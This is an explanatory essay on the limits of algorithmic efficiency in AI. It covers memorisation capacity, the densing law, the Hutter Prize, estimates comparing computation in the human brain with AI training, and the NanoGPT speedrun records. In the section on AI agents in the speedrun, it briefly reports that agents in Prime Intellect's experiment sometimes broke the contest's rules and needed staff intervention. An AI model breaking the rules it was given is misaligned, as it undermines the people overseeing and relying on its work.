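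In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on uniformly random data. Such data have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached this capacity and then began to generalise.

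The two figures measure different things, since answering a question about a fact is harder than reproducing a string. Neither is a fixed limit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a random-label version of the second experiment that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. It rightly treats its maximums as amounts that models achieved, which another training method might exceed.

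Dividing a body of information by these capacities gives the smallest model that could hold it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that remembering the year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits are more than enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The last row uses the earlier estimate of what a very large model could learn from Llama 3's training text, which is 700 billion bits with the 2022 constants and about 390 billion with the re-estimated ones.

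| Information | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion founding years | 9 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| English Wikipedia and textbooks | Under 14 billion | Under 7 billion | Under 3.9 billion |
| Learnable structure in Llama 3's training text | 390–700 billion | 195–350 billion | 110–195 billion |

These minimums apply to facts a model must produce without looking anything up. A model that can search an encyclopedia doesn't need to store it. The minimums also apply to storage, not to the computation per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Li finds that the amount of factual knowledge they store tracks their total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token.

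Real models are usually far larger than the minimum. Li cites an estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

### The densing law

One widely cited trend seems to be heading for this limit. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well, divided by the number the model actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that matches a 14-billion-parameter reference has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the Tsinghua University group behind the law compared 29 openly available models and found that density had doubled about every 3.3 months. The group expected the trend to last for "a considerable period".

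The number of parameters needed for a fixed ability can't keep halving for very long. The table starts with an ability that takes 70 billion parameters today and halves that number every 3.3 months.

| Smallest model that could have the ability | Possible reduction | Time until the trend must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (14 billion bits at 2 bits each) | 10x | 11 months |
| 3.9 billion parameters (14 billion bits at 3.6 bits each) | 18x | 14 months |
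| 1 million parameters | 70,000x | 4.4 years |
| 1 parameter | 70 billion x | 9.9 years |

For an ability that depends on encyclopedic knowledge, the trend would reach its limit in about a year. Nobody has measured how many bits are necessary for skills such as arithmetic or following an argument, so the last two rows are limits on what is conceivable. Density can also rise if a model improves without shrinking. The table's limits don't cover that kind of gain, but a model of fixed size can still know only a limited amount.

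Longer training is one good reason to doubt that the measured trend reflects algorithms alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because small models cost less to run. Under the 2022 constants, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would match Chinchilla's loss. That would raise density sevenfold with no new method, using about one and a half times the training computation. Under the re-estimate, the model would need 20 billion parameters. Even with unlimited text, the same method would need at least about 3 billion parameters to match Chinchilla under the 2022 constants, or 11 billion under the re-estimate.

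Li tested whether density rises for facts as well as for skills. His benchmark has 1,400 questions, such as when a museum was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on, sorted into seven grades of obscurity. Among models whose size is public, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. He then compared 100 such models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to see whether newer ones knew more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law held for facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

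Li concludes that skills compress but facts don't. The evidence about facts is weaker than he suggests. His margin of error extends to 0.33 points a month, a rate at which facts per parameter would double every 14 months. He also counts refusals as wrong answers, so if newer models refuse more often, his results would hide some improvement.

A flat trend also doesn't show that models have run out of storage space. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which could store 3.2 trillion bits at two bits each. That is more than 200 times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, yet Li reports that even a model of this size can't reliably name the field and one piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. He finds that models know facts that appear in many documents, so the obstacle may be how rarely a fact appears in the training text rather than a lack of space to store it.

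The rate for skills is uncertain too. Li illustrates the densing law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That tenfold gain in three years is a doubling every 11 months, whereas the law's doubling every 3.5 months would have given a gain of more than a thousandfold.

### Compressing one file for twenty years

The Hutter Prize shows how progress on a fixed target can slow down. Entrants compress an extract from English Wikipedia without losing any characters. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by moving the text into the program. The file was 100 megabytes until 2020, when the organisers replaced it with a one-gigabyte file. The records below come from *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, and the last column divides each gain by the time since the previous record.

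| Record | File | Total size | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 100 MB | 17.07 MB | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| May 2007 | 100 MB | 16.48 MB | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| May 2009 | 100 MB | 15.95 MB | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| November 2017 | 100 MB | 15.28 MB | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| May 2021 | 1 GB | 115.4 MB | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| July 2023 | 1 GB | 114.2 MB | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| February 2024 | 1 GB | 112.6 MB | 1.4% | 2.5% |
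| September 2024 | 1 GB | 110.8 MB | 1.6% | 2.7% |

Progress slowed sharply over the first decade, then sped up again in 2024. A curve fitted to the records up to 2023 would have predicted much smaller steps. The improvements listed for *fx2-cmix*, the program that set the latest record, include a better order for the articles and new language-processing components. The steps of just over 1% are that size partly because the prize pays nothing for smaller improvements.

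The file must have a shortest possible description, but no general procedure can find it, for the same reason that no computer can run Solomonoff's learner. The best total so far works out at 0.89 bits per character. A model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 250 million parameters to memorise that much information.

The rules also restrict entrants to about one processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours, which limits the size of the models they can run. *cmix-obias*, a later entry with no listed award, combined 15 optimisations to run 76% faster and used the time saved for a larger neural network. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same gigabyte without the prize's hardware limits. By March 2026, the top program, a neural network called nncp, had compressed it to 107.3 megabytes, only about 3% less than the prize record.

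Mahoney's ranking still counts the size of the program, which rules out the kind of model that has driven recent progress in AI. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla would be 140 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the compressed file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte would break even only after compressing 800 terabytes of text. The essay proposes scoring large models on text written after they are finished, so that they cannot have memorised it.

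## What does the human brain show about the room that remains?

The proofs and compression results leave a wide gap between the resources today's methods use and the minimum any method would need. People are the main evidence that better methods could close part of that gap. They learn to speak, read and write programs from far less text than a language model does, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. How much room for improvement this shows depends on how one counts the brain's computation and data, and on how much of the learning was already done by evolution.

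### A lifetime in FLOPs

The usual starting point is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which estimates how many FLOPs per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the brain's activity. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. On average, a spike (a brief electrical pulse) crosses each synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second. If modeling the effect of each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second.

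Carlsmith's other methods serve mainly as checks. One starts with the computation artificial networks use to partly reproduce the functions of the retina or visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would suffice with the right software, and the most efficient way to do the same tasks might need much less.

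At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30, or about 950 million seconds. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also uses 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of human learning.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares both runs with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, using Carlsmith's range of estimates. The last row uses the level he thinks is unlikely to be necessary.

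| Enough to match the brain | Computation by age 30 | Grok 4 used | GPT-4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second | 10²² FLOP | 53,000 times as much | 2,200 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ FLOP | 530 times as much | 22 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 times as much | a fifth as much |
| 10²¹ FLOP per second | 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,900 times less | 45,000 times less |

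By the central estimate, training Grok 4 took 2.7 orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, but the gap could be anywhere from less than one order of magnitude to nearly five across the estimates that Carlsmith finds plausible. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably widened the gap, because training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but developers rarely publish figures for their newest models.

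The ratio measures inefficiency only if the model and the person can do the same things, and they can't. Language models know more facts than anyone alive but still fail at things most adults find easy. Some larger figures avoid this mismatch by assuming a future model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts language models at "very roughly 100,000 times" less efficient than people, but it assumes a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and is as capable as a person. Forethought assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for an AI system that can fully automate AI research, which gives a gap of four orders of magnitude, or between two and six after allowing for uncertainty. These figures depend on forecasts of how much compute future training will take. The largest training runs known today don't show a 100,000-fold gap at Carlsmith's central estimate.

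The largest training run is also a poor guide to how efficient the best methods are. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model had used, but observers did not find it much better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 160 human lifetimes, compared with 530 for Grok 4.

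### What a child hears

The gap in data is wider. Day-long recordings of American families, published by Jill Gilkerson and others in 2017, suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. At the higher rate, a 30-year-old would have heard about 210 million. Reading for an hour a day from age 12 would add another 100 million. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is some 36,000 times as many as this adult has heard or read. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to nearly 90,000.

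These two gaps cannot be multiplied together, because the brain performs far more computation per word. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3's largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹² per word. At Carlsmith's central estimate, an adult's brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each word the person encounters, 900 times as many. Most of that computation goes to seeing, moving and the brain's other functions. The person therefore uses 36,000 times fewer words than the model but only 40 times less computation. This resembles the experiments with scarce text, where developers needed less data because they used more computation on it.

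The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well a language model can do when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants must use fewer than 100 million words in the main track and fewer than 10 million in a smaller one. Models may go over the text up to ten times, but the rules set no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

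The results depend on the test. A standard grammar test called BLiMP measures how often a model gives the correct sentence in a pair, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", a higher probability. The winner of the first contest scored about 85% after training on 100 million words, about the same as Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, reached about 86%, while individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time. But on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, GPT-BERT scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 95% for people.

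Since then, progress has come from refinements. The system that ranked first on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words, and it changed which words it hid as training went on. The organisers of the 2024 contest found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

A hundred million words are thus enough for a model to learn most of the grammar these tests cover. But no entrant has come close to a twelve-year-old's understanding with that many words, so this larger part of the data gap is still open. Giving models more of what children hear doesn't seem to be the solution. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first contest was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. But it also cites work in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar.

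### Evolution's share of the learning

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that a newborn is not an untrained network. A foal walks within hours of birth, so evolution can build in skills that an artificial network has to learn. On this view, human childhood resembles the short post-training that follows a model's enormous pre-training run. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated the neural computation of all our ancestors at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If that counts as human training, the brain is far less efficient than any language model.

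The usual reply is that evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters with four possible values each, so it can hold about six billion bits. Forethought estimates that the brain's inherited learning algorithm takes up at most about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. This is reasonable, since much of the genome has no known function and the rest has to specify a whole body. A billion bits is one bit for every 100,000 synapses, so the genome can contain rules for growing and adjusting connections but not a list of their strengths. A pre-trained model's parameters, by contrast, take up hundreds of gigabytes, and post-training starts from all of them.

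Humans inherit little information through their genome, but even a small prior can replace a lot of data. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a very large model needs about 1.7 billion tokens to learn its first billion bits of structure. That is about 15 times what a child hears by age 12, even at the high end. A genome filled with facts about language could therefore, in principle, replace all of a child's listening.

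What people learn suggests that the genome contains something more like a good general way of learning than a store of knowledge. A baby will pick up whichever language the family speaks. People learn programming and calculus from a few textbooks, even though both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, most of which probably have no effect, so whatever allows only humans to learn algebra must be compact.

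Such an inheritance is part of the algorithm. Finding it by blind search would take Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, but a developer who had found it could use it in every later training run without repeating the search. The brain shows that a learner given a prior of at most a few hundred megabytes can become a competent adult using one lifetime's data and computation. It provides little evidence about how hard that prior is to find, except that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years.

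The objection also changes how to interpret BabyLM. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that, with a child-sized amount of input, the result depends mainly on the prior built into a model's architecture, starting values and training procedure. The contest therefore compares priors more than it measures what the data contain. The poor scores on world knowledge show that nobody has yet built a model with a prior as useful as a child's.

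### Sights, sounds and answers to questions

Children also see, touch and hear things that are not words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. He multiplied 16,000 waking hours by two million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second. By his count, the child has received about fifty times as much data as the training text of the largest language models contained.

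Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner receives, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and most of the stream is irrelevant to the skill being learned. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and go on to master mathematics and law, so those abilities cannot depend on most of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes. Adding images has not solved the problem for small models either. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry in the text-and-image track beat the organisers' baselines.

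Children also choose what to learn from, which may matter more than the number of bytes they take in. They decide what to look at, drop a cup to see what happens, and ask questions when something makes no sense. Each answer can carry far more useful information than a random sentence from the web. BabyLM has tried a version of this in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one.

The sensory objection weakens only the comparison of data. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP already includes everything the brain does with its eyes, ears and hands, so the gap in computation is unchanged. A learner that needed only to read and reason could skip some of that processing, so it might need even less computation.

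### Is FLOP the right unit?

Neurons do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of neurons' chemistry matters to computation. An estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike may be far too low if the branches of a single neuron carry out complicated calculations, while even 1 FLOP per spike may be too high if groups of neurons mostly duplicate each other's work to overcome noise.

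Carlsmith replies that his estimates don't assume the brain does anything resembling FLOPs. They concern a computer that performs the same tasks, by whatever means. This answers the conceptual objection but not the numerical one, since nobody has built such a computer to check the estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that his figures are rough calculations in an unsettled science. He also notes that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. The arguments for a true requirement below his main range seem stronger to him than those for one above it.

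FLOPs also don't measure memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a whole-brain-scale simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. A machine with enough FLOPs per second could still fail to match the brain because it couldn't store the data or move it fast enough.

Given these uncertainties, any of the table's first three rows could be right. The brain probably shows that today's largest runs could use less computation, but the claim that it guarantees a thousandfold reduction depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of 100. The brain's data advantage on text is much more certain.

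### Constraints that chips don't have

The brain's efficiency may itself be far from the best possible. Forethought lists several ways in which biology restricts the brain's choice of algorithm.

Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than in electronics. Doing the same operations faster would not reduce their number, so slow signals make the brain less efficient only indirectly, if at all. An animal has to react within a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen neural steps in a row. The brain must therefore do many operations in parallel, even where a longer chain of steps would need fewer operations in total.

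Synapses also adjust using only what is happening nearby. In an artificial network, the training program calculates how changing each parameter would affect the final error, however many layers away, and adjusts all of them accordingly. Neuroscientists don't know how closely the brain can approximate this.

The third restriction is that the brain cannot share weights. An image-recognition network can learn an edge detector once and apply it at every position in the picture, and a language model applies the same parameters to every token. The brain has separate synapses for each part of the visual field, and changing one set does not change the others.

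Forethought acknowledges that chips have restrictions too, particularly in how fast they can fetch data from memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and algorithm together, while AI researchers have to write programs for chips that already exist. The brain's three restrictions still make it likely that better algorithms than the brain's are possible, but they don't determine how much better. Forethought estimates their combined effect at between 3 and 100 times, and is open that this is a guess.

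### The undertrained brain

Forethought uses a calculation to support one argument that algorithms could become much more efficient than the brain. It treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assumes that the brain processes one data point a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the brain should have had 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many. If so, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with far less computation.

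The saving follows from the scaling law:

1. With N = 10¹⁴ and D = 10⁹, the 2022 constants give an avoidable loss of 0.007 nats from the network's limited size and 1.24 nats from its limited data.
2. The cheapest network with the same total has about 250 million parameters and sees 8.4 billion data points.
3. N × D, and with it the training computation, falls from 10²³ to about 2 × 10¹⁸, a saving of 47,000 times, or 4.7 orders of magnitude.

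Forethought reports a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude, calculated using code by Tamay Besiroglu. The constants that Besiroglu's team re-estimated in 2024 give about 4.7, so the dispute over those constants makes little difference here.

A language model with 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion training tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 150 times as much, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes its output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. The calculation therefore implies that an adult would write worse than GPT-2 if the law applied to the brain. Since adults don't, either the brain follows a different law or one second of its experience is equivalent to many tokens.

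Both possibilities shrink the saving. If each of the brain's data points is worth 10,000 tokens, a lifetime's experience equals ten trillion tokens, a little less than Llama 3's training set, and the same calculation gives a saving of 37 times instead of 47,000. If each is worth two million tokens, the brain's size and experience are already in the right proportion and there is nothing to save. The assumption of one data point per second is equally arbitrary. Forethought itself warns that the best proportions for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's.

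The smaller network would use less computation but need more data. In the original calculation, it needs 8.4 billion data points, which would take 265 years to collect at one per second. A network that looks too large is therefore the right design for an animal that lives only a few decades. Large models also did better in Kim and colleagues' experiments with limited text.

A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. AI developers can give a learner more experience than a brain gets in one lifetime, so they can probably match a brain's abilities with a smaller network than evolution had to use. How many orders of magnitude this saves depends on a scaling law for brains that nobody has measured.

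### Is the brain already close to optimal?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain comes close to the physical limits for a conventional computer in its energy use, its size and the number of steps it needs for a task such as recognising an object. He was replying in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had cited the brain's supposed waste of energy as a reason to expect machines to far surpass it. Cannell leaves out exotic designs, such as reversible computers that avoid erasing bits.

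Critics dispute parts of the physics, including how much energy a signal must lose in a wire. The more important reply for algorithms is that rewriting a program doesn't change the energy a chip uses per operation. Even a brain that used the least possible energy per operation could perform a thousand times more operations than the task requires.

A rough calculation shows how easily the efficiency of the brain's algorithm gets confused with the efficiency of its hardware. By age 30, a 20-watt brain has used about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, 40% of its peak, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 240 million kilowatt-hours, or 46,000 times as much. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, the training run uses 530 times more operations and 88 times more energy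 for each. But if 10¹³ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, nearly the whole difference is in the number of operations, and the brain uses slightly more energy per operation than the chip. If it takes 10¹⁷, nearly the whole difference is in the hardware. Total energy use is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to determine how good the brain's algorithm is.

Cannell also makes what he describes as a softer, less quantitative argument about algorithms. He had expected large neural networks to succeed as developers gave them more computation, and they did. In *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022), he argued that one simple scaling rule fits both animal brains and artificial networks. If evolution and human engineers independently arrived at methods with similar returns, much better methods may not exist. He expects some improvement, but not by many orders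 of magnitude.

The comparison with GPT-4 is compatible with this view if matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. But a correct forecast that existing methods would keep working does not show that other methods would work no better. The schoolbook method of multiplying matrices worked on every size anyone tried, and Strassen still found a faster one in 1969. Cannell's most precise claim about the brain's computations concerns the depth of its visual system, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Depth doesn't limit the total amount of work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes at least ten rounds if each addition combines two of them, and a circuit that does every addition five times over in parallel still finishes in ten. Vision is also much older than abstract reasoning, so evolution has had far longer to refine it.

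### Learning the way the brain does

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, shares Cannell's high opinion of the brain's algorithm but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. He thinks language models learn in a fundamentally different and less efficient way, so a program that learned like the brain could need far less computation.

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything during life. The rest supplies drives and reflexes, such as hunger and an interest in faces. The cortex looks broadly similar across the regions that handle vision, language and planning, which suggests that it learns mostly through one general method. Such a method would fit easily into the genome and would explain how people can master subjects that played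 no part in human evolution.

In *Thoughts on Hardware / Compute Requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed once developers had spent a few years refining it. The card performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Thirty years of experience at that rate would take about 10²³ FLOP, some 5,000 times less than Grok 4's training run. If the learning could be spread over a thousand cards, it would take eleven days.

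Much of this rests on disputed neuroscience. Many researchers believe that the cortex starts with more built-in structure than Byrnes allows, and even a uniform learning method might depend on details of the wiring that are hard to discover. Brain-inspired systems have also failed to outperform mainstream deep learning on language despite decades of work. Byrnes can answer that this is what we would expect if nobody had found the right algorithm yet, and that the genome's size limits how complicated the algorithm's core can be. But even a program that fits into 125 megabytes can be very hard to find, because there are 2 to the power of a billion possibilities. Unlike evolution, researchers have a working example to study, but they can't yet infer the brain's learning rule from its tissue.

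## How much have algorithms gained when task and hardware were held fixed?

The human brain is evidence about learning methods that nobody has found yet. It is easier to measure how fast researchers improve existing methods, as long as the task and hardware stay the same. The most detailed record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a training contest.

### From 45 minutes to 80 seconds

Entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss is at most 3.28 nats on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Everyone uses the same training text and the same machine, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the shortest time wins. Entrants may change almost everything else, from the structure of the model to the low-level code that runs on the chips. They publish the program and logs for every record. The loss differs by about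 0.0014 nats between identical runs, so entrants repeat each run several times to show they didn't reach the target by luck.

The contest began in May 2024 with a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that took 45 minutes.

| Date | Record | Average gain in speed per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 40% |
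| July 2025 | About 3 minutes | Almost none |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8% |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 10% |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 3% |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records, for a total gain of 31x, according to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives a later human record of 79.7 seconds and a time of 77.5 seconds by an automated research system from the company Recursive. The faster time would bring the total gain to 35x, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

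The record training time more than halved in eight months after hardly changing for six months in 2025, when some people who followed the contest thought progress was over. A six-month stall is therefore weak evidence that a task is near its minimum training time.

### What the records consisted of

METR sorted the 77 records by where their main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined gain |
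|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | A faster library for attention | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcuts between distant layers, as in some image networks | 3.0x |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.6x |

Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. The three gains multiply to about 32x, which matches the total apart from rounding.

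METR also graded how original each change was. Shallow changes (such as upgrading a library or adjusting a setting) and moderate ones together gave about 21x, which leaves a further factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. In one of the easier steps, an entrant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released attention library.

The grades are one person's judgement, made with help from Anthropic's Claude. They also cover only the entrant's share of the work. FlexAttention is sophisticated engineering, and every imported idea came from earlier research, so the figures don't show that easy ideas alone could have produced a gain of 21x.

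These results support part of the argument about combinations, since most of the gain came from combining known techniques in one recipe. But the entrants mostly tried one change at a time on the current best program and kept it if it helped, rather than searching through millions of mixtures. That approach works well as long as there are untried techniques to add.

By January 2025, the record-setters had used up much of what researchers had published since GPT-2. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invented idea (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. The drug companies in Teng's study moved the opposite way, from new ingredients towards recombining existing ones. The difference may partly reflect how "invented" is defined, since some of the ideas counted as invented are also combinations. Record 62, for example, combined a 2017 method of storing word information with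 ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The May 2026 record shows how much work a small gain had come to require. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made things worse. Several optimizers failed because they need more than the run's roughly 1,500 training steps to warm up. The change that worked was to subtract some of the attention output that repeats information the model already has about the current token. The model learns how much of this repetition to subtract in each part of the network, using 36 new parameters. This lowered the loss slightly, so the students could cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps and still reach a loss of 3.28, which saved 0.6 seconds.

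One of the students concluded from the failures that replacing an existing part with a better one is generally harder than adding a useful new one, because contestants have already tuned the existing parts for months.

### AI agents in the contest

Some contestants are now AI agents, language models that write and run programs by themselves. Four of the 77 records credit an agent alongside a person. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, but it gave many human records from the same period the same grades. One agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much people guided the agents.

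A larger experiment used a separate track of the contest, in which entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss, however long each step takes. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track for two weeks, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990.

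The agents' gains came from combining published methods. Opus's best recipe relied heavily on techniques that a human contestant had recently posted. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or stopped working. The experiment covered only two models and two weeks, and Prime Intellect regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

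Newer models have done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models, and its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains that each had eight H200 chips for up to eight days. By August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. These figures imply a human record of about 2,600 steps, so people had cut it by 13% since the spring, more than six times the margin by which Opus had beaten them.

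On the main track, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, and most of that time went to ideas that failed. METR puts the cost of those 16 hours at $2,500 but warns that this figure is very uncertain.

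### Does the curve show a ceiling?

The percentage gain per record has become much smaller. The first 20 records each made training about 15% faster on average, and the next 57 only about 1.3% faster. The decline looks milder when gains are measured in multiples of the 45-minute program's efficiency. Efficiency rose from 1 to 15 over the first 20 records (0.7 per record), to 31 over the next 57 (0.3 per record), and to 33 over the five after that (about 0.4 per record).

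In Jones's theory, each new record adds about the same amount of efficiency if ideas are drawn from an exponential distribution, whereas the gains quickly shrink towards zero if they are drawn from a uniform one. After an initial burst of imported ideas, the speedrun looks more like the exponential case. This evidence is only suggestive, because entrants build on each other's programs and their attempts therefore aren't independent draws. Entrants also choose whether to submit two improvements together or as separate records. In addition, a hard limit on efficiency that is still far off wouldn't show up in the data yet.

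Further progress has not become expensive either. If each 1% improvement continued to take 16 hours, doubling training speed would take about 70 such steps, or roughly 1,100 hours and $175,000. That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although many tricks that work for a small model might not help a large one.

Some kinds of gain have a definite limit. Karpathy's program trained on about 10 billion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at six operations per parameter and token. Eight H100 chips have a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so training needs at least 15 minutes. The program took 45 minutes, so perfect use of the chips would have made it about three times as fast. Rounding numbers to eight bits doubles the peak speed. The rest of the 31x speedup had to come from doing fewer operations.

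Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress at MIT, used the published logs to estimate the number of operations needed for each record. He found that running operations faster produced only about a 1.1-fold speedup over the whole contest, and nearly all the rest of the improvement came from using fewer operations. Karpathy's program already included most of the known techniques for using the chips efficiently. If Gundlach is right, better use of the same chips could speed up today's program by at most about 2.6 times at 16-bit precision.

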